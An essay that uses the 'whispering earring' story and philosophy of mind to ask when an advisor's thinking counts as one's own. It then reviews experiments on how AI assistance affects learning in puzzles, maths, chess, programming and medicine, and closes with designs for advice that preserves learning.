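The first premise, *functional continuity*, draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological continuity matters more than whether one survives. The essayist compares a mind to an abacus, and argues that if a computer program gives the same output as the abacus for every input, it would be silly to say the program only pretends to calculate. The essayist in effect answers yes to Alexander's question about swallowing the worm, at least if no gentler procedure is available.

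For the fifth premise, the essayist points out that nobody consciously works out the muscle contractions needed to say a word. The essayist also takes stimulants for ADHD, which make it easier to pursue goals they have with or without the drug.

The essayist claims only that the story's moral depends on a disputed theory of identity, not that the earring is safe. On this reading, the earring's first advice is a courtesy to wearers who would regard the process as death, and the essayist suspects that someone who didn't mind would never hear it. Kadmi Rachumion found no wearer who hadn't heard the warning, though perhaps none of them held the essayist's views.

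### A jewel that copies and an earring that improves

The essayist's model is Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me", in which people carry a jewel in their heads that learns to do whatever their brain does. According to a commenter on Scott Alexander's post, surgeons can remove the brain once the jewel's predictions of its responses are indistinguishable from perfect, and the person then lives on in the jewel.

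A commenter objected that the earring is nothing like the jewel. The commenter argued that the jewel makes the decisions you would have made, while the earring makes more effective decisions towards the same goals and so is not a copy of you. The essayist replied that their Ritalin also leads to better decisions, and that a wheelchair can help a partly paralysed man get around even if his legs waste further. The essayist asked what principle anybody had violated in these cases. The two never agreed on whether a much better decision-maker can still be the same person.

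The Ritalin example shows that better performance doesn't prove that somebody else did the work. We can tell the cases apart by asking what would happen if the person had less skill. If the retired accountant knew no sudoku techniques, a stimulant would only help her look at the grid for longer, and a jewel that copied her would fail too. The earring would still fill in the grid. Her skill makes no difference to the result, so it is hard to credit her with the solution. The wheelchair example fits this too, since a wheelchair helps a man who wants to cross town but not one who wants to walk there.

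The premise about the wasted brain has a similar gap. If the wearer still likes her usual breakfast and loves her family, information about her must be stored somewhere, presumably in the earring. But an advisor needs such information just to give good advice. Another commenter remarked that a scientist can understand and predict an ant without the ant living inside him. The earring may contain a detailed model of the accountant and consult it only to find out what she would enjoy, while something much cleverer solves her puzzles.

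Nothing guarantees that the earring will keep following the model, either. A reader called uugr pointed out that an earring that maximises happiness will keep the wearer in character only as long as that makes her happiest. The essayist answered that the story never shows the earring making a wearer act out of character. That is true, but the story gives almost no detail about the wearers' characters.

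A reply to *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* argued that if a mind consists of real numbers with endless decimals, no physical device can copy it exactly, and checking that an approximation is good enough may take an impossible amount of computation. Another reader answered that the later decimals don't matter, because someone whose numbers changed slightly would still be the same person. This seems right about the copying, but it doesn't explain how anybody would check the approximation.

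A reader of the same essay *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* on Substack raised another possibility, that the wearer's consciousness fades and doesn't reappear in the earring. A commenter in 2012 had already suggested that the earring turns people into *philosophical zombies*, which behave like conscious people but experience nothing. Alexander couldn't rule this out but wouldn't have expected it. Someone who wants to experience solving a puzzle would get that experience only if Alexander is right.

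### The exchange about chess

The reader who said that Magnus Carlsen would play less chess by copying Stockfish also objected more broadly that the earring can't do anything without removing experiences such as planning, reasoning under uncertainty and struggling to be happy. The reader said that people may choose to give these experiences up, but shouldn't pretend that they were never theirs.

The essayist replied that they had never pretended this and didn't value those experiences much for their own sake. They have depression as well as ADHD, and want treatment, not the struggle. They doubted that the mathematician John von Neumann missed struggling with 1 + 1. They said that people who enjoy playing chess should play, and people who only want to win can use Stockfish.

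This concedes the point that matters for cognition-defined goals. If a strong advisor's moves became the player's own just because she adopted them, she could copy Stockfish and still be playing chess. The essayist could answer that Stockfish, unlike the earring, contains no model of Carlsen. But to improve on Carlsen's chess, the earring would have to find moves he wouldn't have found, and knowing his tastes isn't enough to find them.

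Another reader felt tempted to wear the earring for real-world tasks but not at all for a favourite video game such as *Slay the Spire*, and took this as support for Alexander. The contrast may only show that the reader's work consists mostly of end-state goals. Somebody who loves their work as much as this reader loves the game would presumably be just as reluctant to wear the earring for work.

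### What it proves that nobody regretted it

The lack of regret among the 274 wearers makes it unlikely that they all lost something they still cared about. If they had, and each independently had just a 5% chance of saying so, the chance of all 274 keeping quiet would be 0.95²⁷⁴, which is less than one in a million. But they may have stopped caring about what they lost.

In the earring's last stage, we can't be sure that a wearer's report of happiness is her own. One of the earring's commands is "Articulate the letter p", so when she says how happy she is, the earring has chosen the words. The essayist admits that wearers may have been unable to express regret. We can count her words as approval only if we already accept that the earring's thinking is hers, but her approval was supposed to be part of the evidence for that.

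In 2012 a reader called ari_rahikkala proposed "Consequence Glasses", a device that would be harder to refuse. The glasses change how things look, sound and taste according to their consequences. Salad tastes amazing, dishonest people look dishonest, and someone pitching a bad career move has an annoying voice. The wearer sets the strength with a knob and still makes every decision. But ari_rahikkala worried that the only way to find out whether to wear the glasses might be to put them on and look in a mirror.

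Someone's opinion of an influence can be useful evidence even if the influence shaped that opinion. Education changes what people value, and many adults are rightly glad that somebody made them learn to read. Their approval is good evidence because they know what reading lets them do and can compare it with being unable to read a foreign script. People who regret part of their education also say so, which shows that education doesn't prevent people from criticising it.

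The essayist's stimulants pass a stricter test, because the essayist says they still approve of their medicated self after the drug wears off. A wearer who never takes the earring off cannot make this comparison. A person who uses an AI assistant can make it by working without the assistant for a few weeks and then asking herself whether she wants it back. Her answer means more if she can still do the work alone, because otherwise she may want the assistant back only because she now needs it. It also helps if she wrote down beforehand what she was afraid of losing.

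A person's later approval is therefore good evidence when she can still notice the loss, still holds the standards that would make it a loss, and could say so. Approval given in advance avoids the advisor's influence, but she may not yet know what she would be giving up.

### Notebooks, calculators and chess engines

A tool can also become part of someone's mind without copying the person. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking when it is one that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head.

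One of their examples is the video game *Tetris*, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape by ninety degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether a shape will fit. Sudoku solvers similarly pencil small candidate digits into cells. The marks store some of what the solver would otherwise have to remember, but hardly anyone would deny that a solver who used them had solved the puzzle.

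Their best-known example is about belief. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this argument about beliefs from the one about processing, for which a calculator that somebody always carries is a better example.

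Clark and Chalmers support their claim with four features of Otto's notebook. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he wrote that information down because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They are less sure that a belief needs the last feature. The table applies all four to other tools, although calculators and chess engines mainly process information and don't store beliefs.

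| Feature | Otto's notebook | Pocket calculator | Chess engine | Earring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person consults it whenever relevant | Yes | If she always carries it | Not in a tournament | Yes |
| Easy to use | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the rules allow it | Yes |
| The person endorses the result automatically | Yes | Yes | Usually | She obeys by reflex |
| She endorsed the content earlier | Yes | No | No | No |

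The earring does well on the first three, but "endorses" is too strong a word for what the wearer does in the last stage. Otto reads an address and uses it to carry out his own plan to see an exhibition. A wearer who contracts her biceps when she hears a click isn't using the information for a plan of her own, because the earring has already made the plan.

The last feature, past endorsement, also matters more here than it does for Otto, because his notebook holds things he once learned himself, whereas the earring's advice is new to the wearer every time. If past endorsement weren't needed, and the accountant always carried a sudoku book that she consulted and trusted completely, the first three features would suggest that she already believes every solution printed at the back. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar question about a page somebody hasn't read yet, but don't answer it. One defender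 of extended minds accepts that people would count as already knowing a great deal, as long as their brains know what is stored, roughly how reliable it is, how to get it and how to combine it with other knowledge.

But even if we accept this, copying still isn't solving. If the accountant had seen the solution yesterday and remembered every digit, the information would be in her head and certainly hers, but writing it down wouldn't be solving the puzzle. The extended mind thesis can show that a process belongs to somebody's mind, but not that it is the process her goal requires.

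Present AI systems have a harder time meeting the conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, whereas users of a language model shouldn't automatically endorse its answers. A well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended". This is awkward for the reply, because under these conditions the model's thinking counts as the user's own only if she stops checking it. The essayist, for example, used Claude to help structure drafts of the essay, and says that the arguments are their own, that they checked the results and that they endorse every claim. These are good reasons to call the essay theirs, but they also mean that the essayist consulted Claude and didn't extend their own thinking with it.

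Clark himself is cautious about a related case. For *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by looking up passages from 58 of his publications. They concluded that the chatbot and its library don't form an extended system, even though the chatbot needs the library to answer as it does. This suggests that depending on something isn't enough to make it part of you, though it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can be part of its user's mind.

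*Enacting Media* notes that Clark elsewhere emphasises outside structures that *complement* what the brain can do alone. Pencil marks complement the accountant's reasoning in this way, but a finished grid replaces it. Philosophers can therefore accept extended minds and still worry about education. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) takes this perspective on learning and argues that generative AI risks reducing students' own cognitive activity.

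### Being told why

The philosopher Alison Hills holds that *testimony*, or being told something, can let you know that something is true without understanding why. Suppose a reliable friend tells you that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. You may now know that it is wrong, and even the reason. To understand why, according to Hills, you also have to grasp how the reason supports the conclusion. This takes abilities such as following and giving explanations and drawing conclusions yourself. You might show these abilities by working out whether it is also wrong to reuse your own old essay, which isn't stealing from anybody.

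*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses one possible explanation of why trusting other people on moral questions seems odd, which is that you should try to gain and use moral understanding instead. The explanation also applies to a student who wants to know why the square root of 2 isn't a fraction. Her advisor can tell her the reason, but she may still be unable to say why the same proof fails for the square root of 4.

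*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* replies that someone who simply defers to a speaker may gain no understanding, but *cooperative* testimony can be a source of it. A good tutorial seems to work like this. The student objects that 4 is even too, the tutor asks her what happens to q in that case, and she sees the difference. Much of her understanding came from what the tutor said, but she had to think it through.

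Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, rejects Hills's sharp distinction between understanding and knowledge. She argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills defines it too narrowly to explain why first-hand experience matters for it. Her account does little to defend the earring, since its wearers don't gain that ability or experience by being told what to do.

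The earring's usual advice is about as far from cooperative testimony as possible, because "Better for you if you..." gives no reason. It could apparently give reasons, since Kadmi questioned it for two hours. If the student wore it in her exam, it could also move her mouth through a perfect explanation of the proof and answer every follow-up question, and the examiner would conclude that she understood. But if she followed none of what she was saying, she would be as puzzled as before.

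### What the reply saves

For *exercise*, the advisor's thinking counts as the person's own only if it is the thinking she wanted to do and she does it herself. An exact jewel might meet this condition because it would reason as she does, with the same skill and the same mistakes. The earring and Stockfish don't, because their better results come from reasoning she never did. People can still set their goals so that more help counts, as puzzle solvers already do with pencil marks.

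The reply works best for *ability*. Clark and Chalmers compare removing a tool that somebody relies on with removing part of her brain, since her competence drops either way. On their view, testing her without the tool tests only part of her. An engineer who always has a calculator has lost little if she can no longer do long division. But this holds only while the tool is available, and New Scientist reports that Clark himself worries about people being vulnerable if power cuts take away their AI services. An engineer whose advisor is sometimes wrong also needs enough ability of her own to notice when its answer can't be right.

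*Understanding* benefits most from an advisor's words and least from adopting its results. The student's tutor can give her the reason, the counterexample and the question that makes her notice the difference, and the understanding will be entirely hers even though she would never have reached it alone. But she has to see for herself how the reason supports the conclusion, which she can fail to do even if she remembers a correct explanation.

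## What experiments show about help that does the thinking

Someone who always has a calculator can't easily tell how well she would do without it. Experimenters can find out by taking the help away. They usually assign people at random to practise a task with help or alone, then test everyone on similar tasks without help. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the final test is probably due to the help.

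### Puzzles with hints for sale

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used a task quite similar to sudoku. Players had to arrange six objects according to five logical rules that allowed only one order. They had two attempts at each puzzle, and after the first they learned how many objects were in the right place, but not which ones.

Wu and colleagues recruited 150 American adults with university degrees and split them into three groups. Everybody worked alone for about eight minutes, did puzzles for 20 minutes with or without help, then worked alone again. One group had no help. The other two had a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth a few cents, and each click cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" behind the button was a simulation that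 was never wrong. The researchers analysed 124 participants, after excluding mainly people who seemed inattentive or misreported their use of the button.

| Condition | People | Average clicks | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 | None | 1.95 |
| Costly help | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 |

All three groups improved, and the groups that clicked more improved less. But the evidence for a real difference is weak. The gap between no help and cheap help was significant only at the 10% level, in a one-sided test that could detect harm but not benefit. If cheap help made no difference, a gap this large in that direction would still turn up about one time in ten.

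Accuracy in the final phase was also about the same in every group. The people who had had cheap help took longer, at 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for those who had had none, so any harm from the help was to their speed. The group with costly help was the quickest, at 87 seconds, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that more help means less skill.

The experiment may have missed a larger effect because 33 of the 82 people with a button never pressed it and so practised just as the group without help did. In the final phase, people who had clicked at least once got 3.42 objects right per minute and everyone else got 3.86. But people chose whether to click, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to, so the help may not explain the difference.

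Wu and colleagues then measured each person's *solo share*, the fraction of the time on a puzzle that the person spends working before first asking for help, averaged over all the puzzles in the 20 minutes. Someone who takes 90 seconds on a puzzle and first clicks for help after 60 has a solo share of two thirds for that puzzle, and someone who never clicks has a solo share of 1.

The researchers estimated each person's ability before and after from accuracy and speed in the two unaided phases. People who spent more of the 20 minutes working alone gained more ability, even after adjusting for their initial ability. Each extra minute of solo work was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% quicker answers at the end. The number of clicks for help did not predict improvement. This suggests that how much people think before asking matters more than how often they ask, although the estimate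 for solo work is imprecise and its 95% interval only just excludes zero.

It is also a correlation. The cost of a click was assigned at random, but each person with a button chose when to press it. Someone who enjoys logic puzzles may wait longer before asking for help and also learn faster, with or without the button. The model adjusts for starting ability, which eight minutes of puzzles can measure only roughly, and it includes no measure of interest. To show that solo work causes the gain, an experimenter would have to control how long people work alone, for example by locking the button for a random length of time on each puzzle.

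### Giving up sooner

Help that does the thinking can weaken people's skills, and it may also make them stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested both effects in three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

The original trial had 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, some participants had a chatbot, GPT-5, beside the problems. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Liu and colleagues later repeated the trial with some improvements and ran another with reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

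| Trial | People analysed | Solved: had AI before | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI before | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone left could do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without a chatbot and only 6 of the 191 with one, so weak solvers mostly stayed in the chatbot group but were removed from the other.

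In the repeat experiment, everyone took a short test before getting any help, and Liu and colleagues used it to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Six points is therefore the better estimate of the gap in fraction problems solved.

The six-point gap could have appeared without anyone becoming worse at fractions. The people without a chatbot had just warmed up by working through 11 fraction problems themselves, while many of the others had copied answers. This explanation works less well for the reading trial, because five practice questions are unlikely to improve an adult's reading much.

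Glessmer (2026), a teaching blogger who praises a different experiment in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, doubts that skipping shows a lack of persistence. Participants earned about $3 regardless of how long they took or how many answers they got right. She says she wouldn't have felt like doing fractions either if the experimenters had encouraged her to use AI and then suddenly taken it away. The people without a chatbot got the same pay and skipped less, so pay can't be the whole explanation. But nobody had just told them they could leave the work to a chatbot. Glessmer is fairly sure the effect doesn't last beyond the session. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether it does.

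The researchers also asked the chatbot users in the repeat experiment how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot.

Some of the gap between those who wanted hints and those who wanted answers could come from differences between the people rather than from the help they got. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the chatbot at all, and they solved 89%, compared with 77% for the people without a chatbot. Both groups had practised alone, so those who ignored the chatbot were probably better or keener from the start, even though the short test at the beginning didn't reveal a significant difference.

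### Answers and hints

People who ask for hints may differ from people who ask for answers, so measuring the effect of each kind of help requires assigning it at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot that would give them the answer, others used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and the rest practised without either.

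KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those working alone, then scored 17% worse on a test taken without it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites this 17% figure. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems than those working alone and did about as well on the test.

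A teacher who had seen only the practice scores would have ranked these groups wrongly, because the students who solved the fewest practice problems came joint first in the test. The hints prevented the harm, but it is a little disappointing that the students who received them learned no more than they would have with pencil and paper, even though they more than doubled their practice score.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch". Another possibility is that it taught some of them wrong methods, since chatbots in 2023 made many mistakes in mathematics. An advisor that is always right wouldn't teach wrong methods, but the button in the logic puzzles was always right too, and the chatbot in the fraction trials had access to the correct solutions. At least in the fraction trials, accuracy didn't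 prevent the drop.

Programmers show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning a new library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Wu and colleagues, the study found that AI assistance could weaken the programmers' grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Those who stayed mentally engaged while using the assistant still learned. Liu and colleagues point out that the sample was small, and here too participants chose how to use the assistant. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many coding experiments. It found that generative AI makes people more productive while they have it but has no significant effect on what they learn. It is therefore unclear whether AI assistance harms programmers' learning on average.

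A tutor that gives hints also has to stop before it gives away the answer. Long before chatbots, some teaching programs gave hints in steps, with the answer at the end. Students discovered that they could keep clicking until it appeared, a habit known as *hint abuse* or "gaming the system". Maier and colleagues report that students who did this tended to learn less. This is another correlation, since students who are completely lost have the most reason to click through to the end. But the habit does show that labelling something a hint doesn't make students think.

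Research on help-seeking distinguishes the same two kinds of request. An *instrumental* request is for just enough help to carry on, and an *executive* request is for someone else to solve the problem. The accountant makes an executive request when she asks "What goes here?" and would make an instrumental one if she asked which part of the grid to look at.

### Chess players and the best move

Chess is useful for studying strong advisors because computers play far better than any human and can judge every move. In an experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, about 300 players from 55 countries played full games. They ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 had master titles. In some games, the computer showed players the best move at critical moments (an *action signal*). In others, it only flagged the moment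 as important (an *attention signal*). In the rest, it gave no help.

Action signals helped players most at the critical move, but over the following moves those players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals improved the critical move less, but they also improved play in the moves after it. Both kinds of signal were better overall than no help. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players often needed to be told more, because knowing that a position contains something important isn't much use to a player who can't find it.

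One player admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Laziness may not be the only reason for the later mistakes. A player who is told a strong move ends up in a position she hadn't planned, perhaps without knowing what the move was for. She would then play worse because she doesn't understand this game, even if she is as skilled as before. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it followed players only to the end of the game, so it doesn't show whether the advice changed how much anyone learned.

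Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested learning in a separate 12-week experiment with 216 members of chess clubs who had trained for at least a year. About half were 18 or younger. Participants could earn bonuses of up to $150. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes the software, which differed little between the groups. Everyone played against a computer set to their own level. It alerted them when the position contained an optimal move and afterwards told them whether they had found it. One group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

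INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students who could get AI help on demand improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who could not. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the students some weeks later. Of these experiments, this one provides the strongest evidence on whether the effect lasts.

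The students with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. They also played 24% fewer training games, so part of their disadvantage may come from playing less rather than from thinking less in each game. The button still caused the disadvantage, since it was the only difference between the groups, but a tutor that kept people playing might do less harm.

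The losses came from asking for help with positions that were hard for the student but within reach. Asking about very easy positions, or ones far beyond the student's ability, made little difference. This makes sense if people learn from thinking that they can only just manage. This finding is less secure than the difference between the groups, because students chose when to press the button. More skilled players were no better protected than beginners. More motivated players lost less, but still learned less than they would have without the button.

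Both groups improved, so the button didn't make students worse at chess. Glessmer notes that both also learned more than club members who hadn't used the software, though those members weren't randomly assigned. In 2012 pktechgirl wanted to know whether she would learn faster with the earring or without it. These results suggest that she might learn faster with it, but more slowly than with an advisor that withheld the best move. Students with the button learned less than half as fast as students with that kind of advisor.

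Even advice that comes after the thinking can go wrong. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, followed 52,000 players on an online chess platform and found that people were much more likely to ask for AI feedback on their successes than on their failures. Feedback on failures was associated with better play later, and feedback on successes with worse play. Analysing a finished game by computer doesn't replace the player's thinking during it, but players who do this mostly for their wins are reviewing the games that have least to teach them.

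### When people learned more with help

The most favourable result for AI help comes from physics teaching at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with *active learning* classes, in which students work on problems rather than just listen. The 194 students studied surface tension and fluid flow over two weeks in autumn 2023, each learning one topic from the tutor and the other in class. They learned significantly more from the tutor, and in less time.

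This doesn't contradict the results from the Turkish school, because Kestin and colleagues compared one kind of teaching with another. They designed the tutor around the same teaching principles as the class, so students had to think with either. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024) adds that the tutor's advantage was in giving students a first proper introduction to difficult material. The researchers hope tutors could cover such material at home and leave class time for harder problems. The experiment doesn't show how well the students could solve those harder problems months later.

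Help can also beat practising alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. People with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had none. People with help written by human tutors improved slightly less than the ChatGPT group, but the difference wasn't significant. The ChatGPT help included worked solutions, which suggests that seeing the answer doesn't always prevent learning. Somebody who doesn't know how to add fractions won't learn by repeatedly getting sums wrong, but she can learn the method from a worked solution if she then has to use it herself.

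*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. Expert judges rated trainees with an AI tutor slightly higher than trainees taught by experts, by 0.20 points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.39). The reviewers rated the certainty of this result as low. The tutor couldn't have taken over the work because the trainees had to hold the instruments themselves, a safeguard that few mathematics students have.

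Reviews of education more broadly are also mostly positive, but it is hard to tell from them how students perform without help. *Phase-Specific Effects of AI in Self-Regulated Learning* combined 35 studies from 2013 to 2025 on how well students manage their own learning. AI improved results by about 0.5 standard deviations on average, and generative AI by about 0.8. The effect was strongest while students were doing the task, when one would expect help to look beneficial whether or not the benefit lasts.

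*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between short and long interventions, or between ways of measuring the outcome. This is mildly reassuring about harm that builds up over time. But an average over many courses can combine tutors that make students think with chatbots that write their essays, so it could be positive even if the chatbots did harm.

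### Months and years

Most of these experiments last an hour or less. At the end of 2025, a review by Microsoft (2025) reported no long-term data on how generative AI affects learning outcomes in classrooms. A few studies, some already under way by then, have covered longer periods.

André Barcaui of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro had 120 university students study artificial intelligence for an assignment, half of them with ChatGPT. ScienceAlert reports that in a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT users scored 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85. Barcaui explains in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* that he registered the prediction before seeing the data. The test measured what students remembered, though, and someone can forget facts about machine learning without getting worse at working things out.

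Records from ordinary use cover more people and longer periods than experiments do, but AI use in them isn't randomly assigned. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026 that FutureEd notes has not yet been peer reviewed, compares such records from a mathematics learning platform before and after students began to shift work to AI. On randomly assigned questions that students had to answer under supervision, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25%. A student who would have got 75% right would now get about 69%. On unsupervised questions, the odds rose substantially. Both changes are hard to explain without something that helps students when they are unsupervised, so AI is a more likely cause than, say, worse teaching.

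Results are more mixed among people who practise programming for fun and competition. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for a style of practice that may be a sign of AI use. Users who practised more in this style improved more slowly, unless they were linked to teams for one of two major international competitions. Among newer users who had reached the student competition, those who shifted further towards this style did better in contests without AI.

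The paper's explanation is that these competitions select for people's own skill. Someone who uses AI to practise more qualifies, while someone who lets it do her practice doesn't. If so, two people can have the same practice records and very different abilities. But the website doesn't enforce any ban on AI, so some of the skill growth it records may also be the AI's rather than the person's.

All of these studies concern people who are still learning. The best evidence that people can lose skills they already have comes from medicine. Maier and colleagues describe a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The endoscopists had used AI for months to help them spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When they then worked without the AI, they found fewer adenomas than before they had used it. The study, which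 covered several hospitals, was observational, so something else that changed over the same months may explain the drop.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the wider problem the *stock–formation gap*. AI companies have records of millions of people using skills they already have, and these records don't show whether anyone is forming new ones. Controlled experiments can show this, but only for a few hundred people at a time. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

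### Whether people notice

People could protect themselves from much of this if they noticed it happening, but the Turkish students who practised with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. Maier and colleagues note that this is common when people practise with support and then have to manage without it.

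Outsiders can make the same mistake. Wu and colleagues predicted people's performance in the final phase of the logic puzzles from their performance in the middle phase. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had used the button, and too low by 0.15 for those who hadn't. An employer who judges a trainee by her assisted work would make a similar error.

The chess students, by contrast, were aware of the problem. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many reported that the button took away their sense of accomplishment, and another student wanted "to think for myself, not use the button". They still pressed it more and more. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would prefer, 40% of the students with the button chose no tips at all, which was the most popular answer in that group. Glessmer interprets this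 as a wish to avoid temptation.

The problem may be easier to notice in chess, because a player is unlikely to think she found a move herself when the button revealed it. The chess students also had 12 weeks to notice it, compared with four sessions in the Turkish school.

So telling people about the harm addresses their ignorance but not the temptation. Temptation also causes trouble for an advisor that learns from behaviour. People clicked more and more often to have moves revealed, but in the survey they said they wanted the opposite. Both the clicks and the survey answers count as stated goals. An advisor that relied on the thousands of clicks would conclude that it should make the button bigger.

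### What a test without help can measure

Exercise, ability and understanding can come apart, so it matters which of them an experiment measures.

| Experiment | What it measured after the help | Component | How long after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Speed and accuracy on new puzzles | Ability | Minutes |
| Fractions and reading | Problems solved and skipped | Ability and willingness to try | At once |
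| Turkish mathematics lessons | Score on a test | Ability | After practice |
| Programmers and a new library | Concepts, code reading, debugging | Understanding and ability | After the task |
| Chess signals | Quality of the next moves | Ability within one game | The same game |
| Chess training | Play without help, and what students said about it | Ability and partly exercise | 12 weeks, and again later |
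| Harvard physics | Learning from one lesson | Mainly understanding | After the lesson |
| ChatGPT assignment | Knowledge remembered | Neither ability nor understanding directly | 45 days |

Hardly any studies have measured exercise, meaning the thinking a person does at the time. A test afterwards can't detect its loss, because the accountant doesn't get worse at sudoku when somebody fills in one grid for her. To measure the loss, a researcher would have to ask her about it or see whether she would give anything up to keep the advisor quiet. The chess surveys come closest to doing this.

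These experiments are also the closest thing to evidence on whether an advisor can replace a goal. Students with the button played fewer games and found them less rewarding, which could be how a person gradually stops caring about chess. But students who complain that they want to think for themselves still have that goal. A study of replacement would have to ask people what they want before they get the advisor and again a year or two later, including those who no longer see anything wrong.

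None of these experiments tested an advisor as capable as the earring. The logic-puzzle button was never wrong, but it could only reveal where one object went. A chess computer comes closer, because within a game its moves are better than any the player would have found. But it can't determine whether she wants to win this game or become a better player, or whether she should spend the evening on chess at all. The participants could also go back to thinking for themselves as soon as the session ended, which no wearer of the earring did for long.

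## Designing advice that leaves the thinking to the person

The button that revealed the best chess move improved the player's next move, as intended, but its design did not account for how well the player would do alone a month later. A designer who cares about that later performance has to include it somewhere in the design, most directly in the advisor's objective.

### Putting future ability into the objective

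In *shared autonomy*, a person and a computer control a machine together. The standard method, blending, adds the person's input to what an expert would do, with a weight of α (between 0 and 1) on the expert's input and 1 − α on the person's. If α is 0.8, a learner driver gets round a racetrack mostly because of the expert's steering. She can't tell how much her own steering contributed to a good corner, so she may learn to repeat a mistake that the computer corrected.

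Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, tried to keep the safety of blending without losing the learning. Their method steers people towards situations they can learn from:

1. For each situation, estimate how well the learner would do from there with help and without it. The difference, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the situation's *learnability*.
2. From the current situation, simulate several short continuations.
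3. Score each one as J = w₁ × (average learnability) + w₂ × (task reward). In racing, the task reward is higher for a quicker route.
4. Take the first action of the best continuation, then plan again.
5. Give less help where learnability is high, by replacing α with α × (1 − learnability). If α is 0.8 and learnability is 0.75, the expert's weight falls to 0.2.
6. Update the estimates as the learner improves.

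The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the range of tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The method searches for corners in this range, because help adds little on a corner she has mastered, and she fails even with help on one far beyond her.

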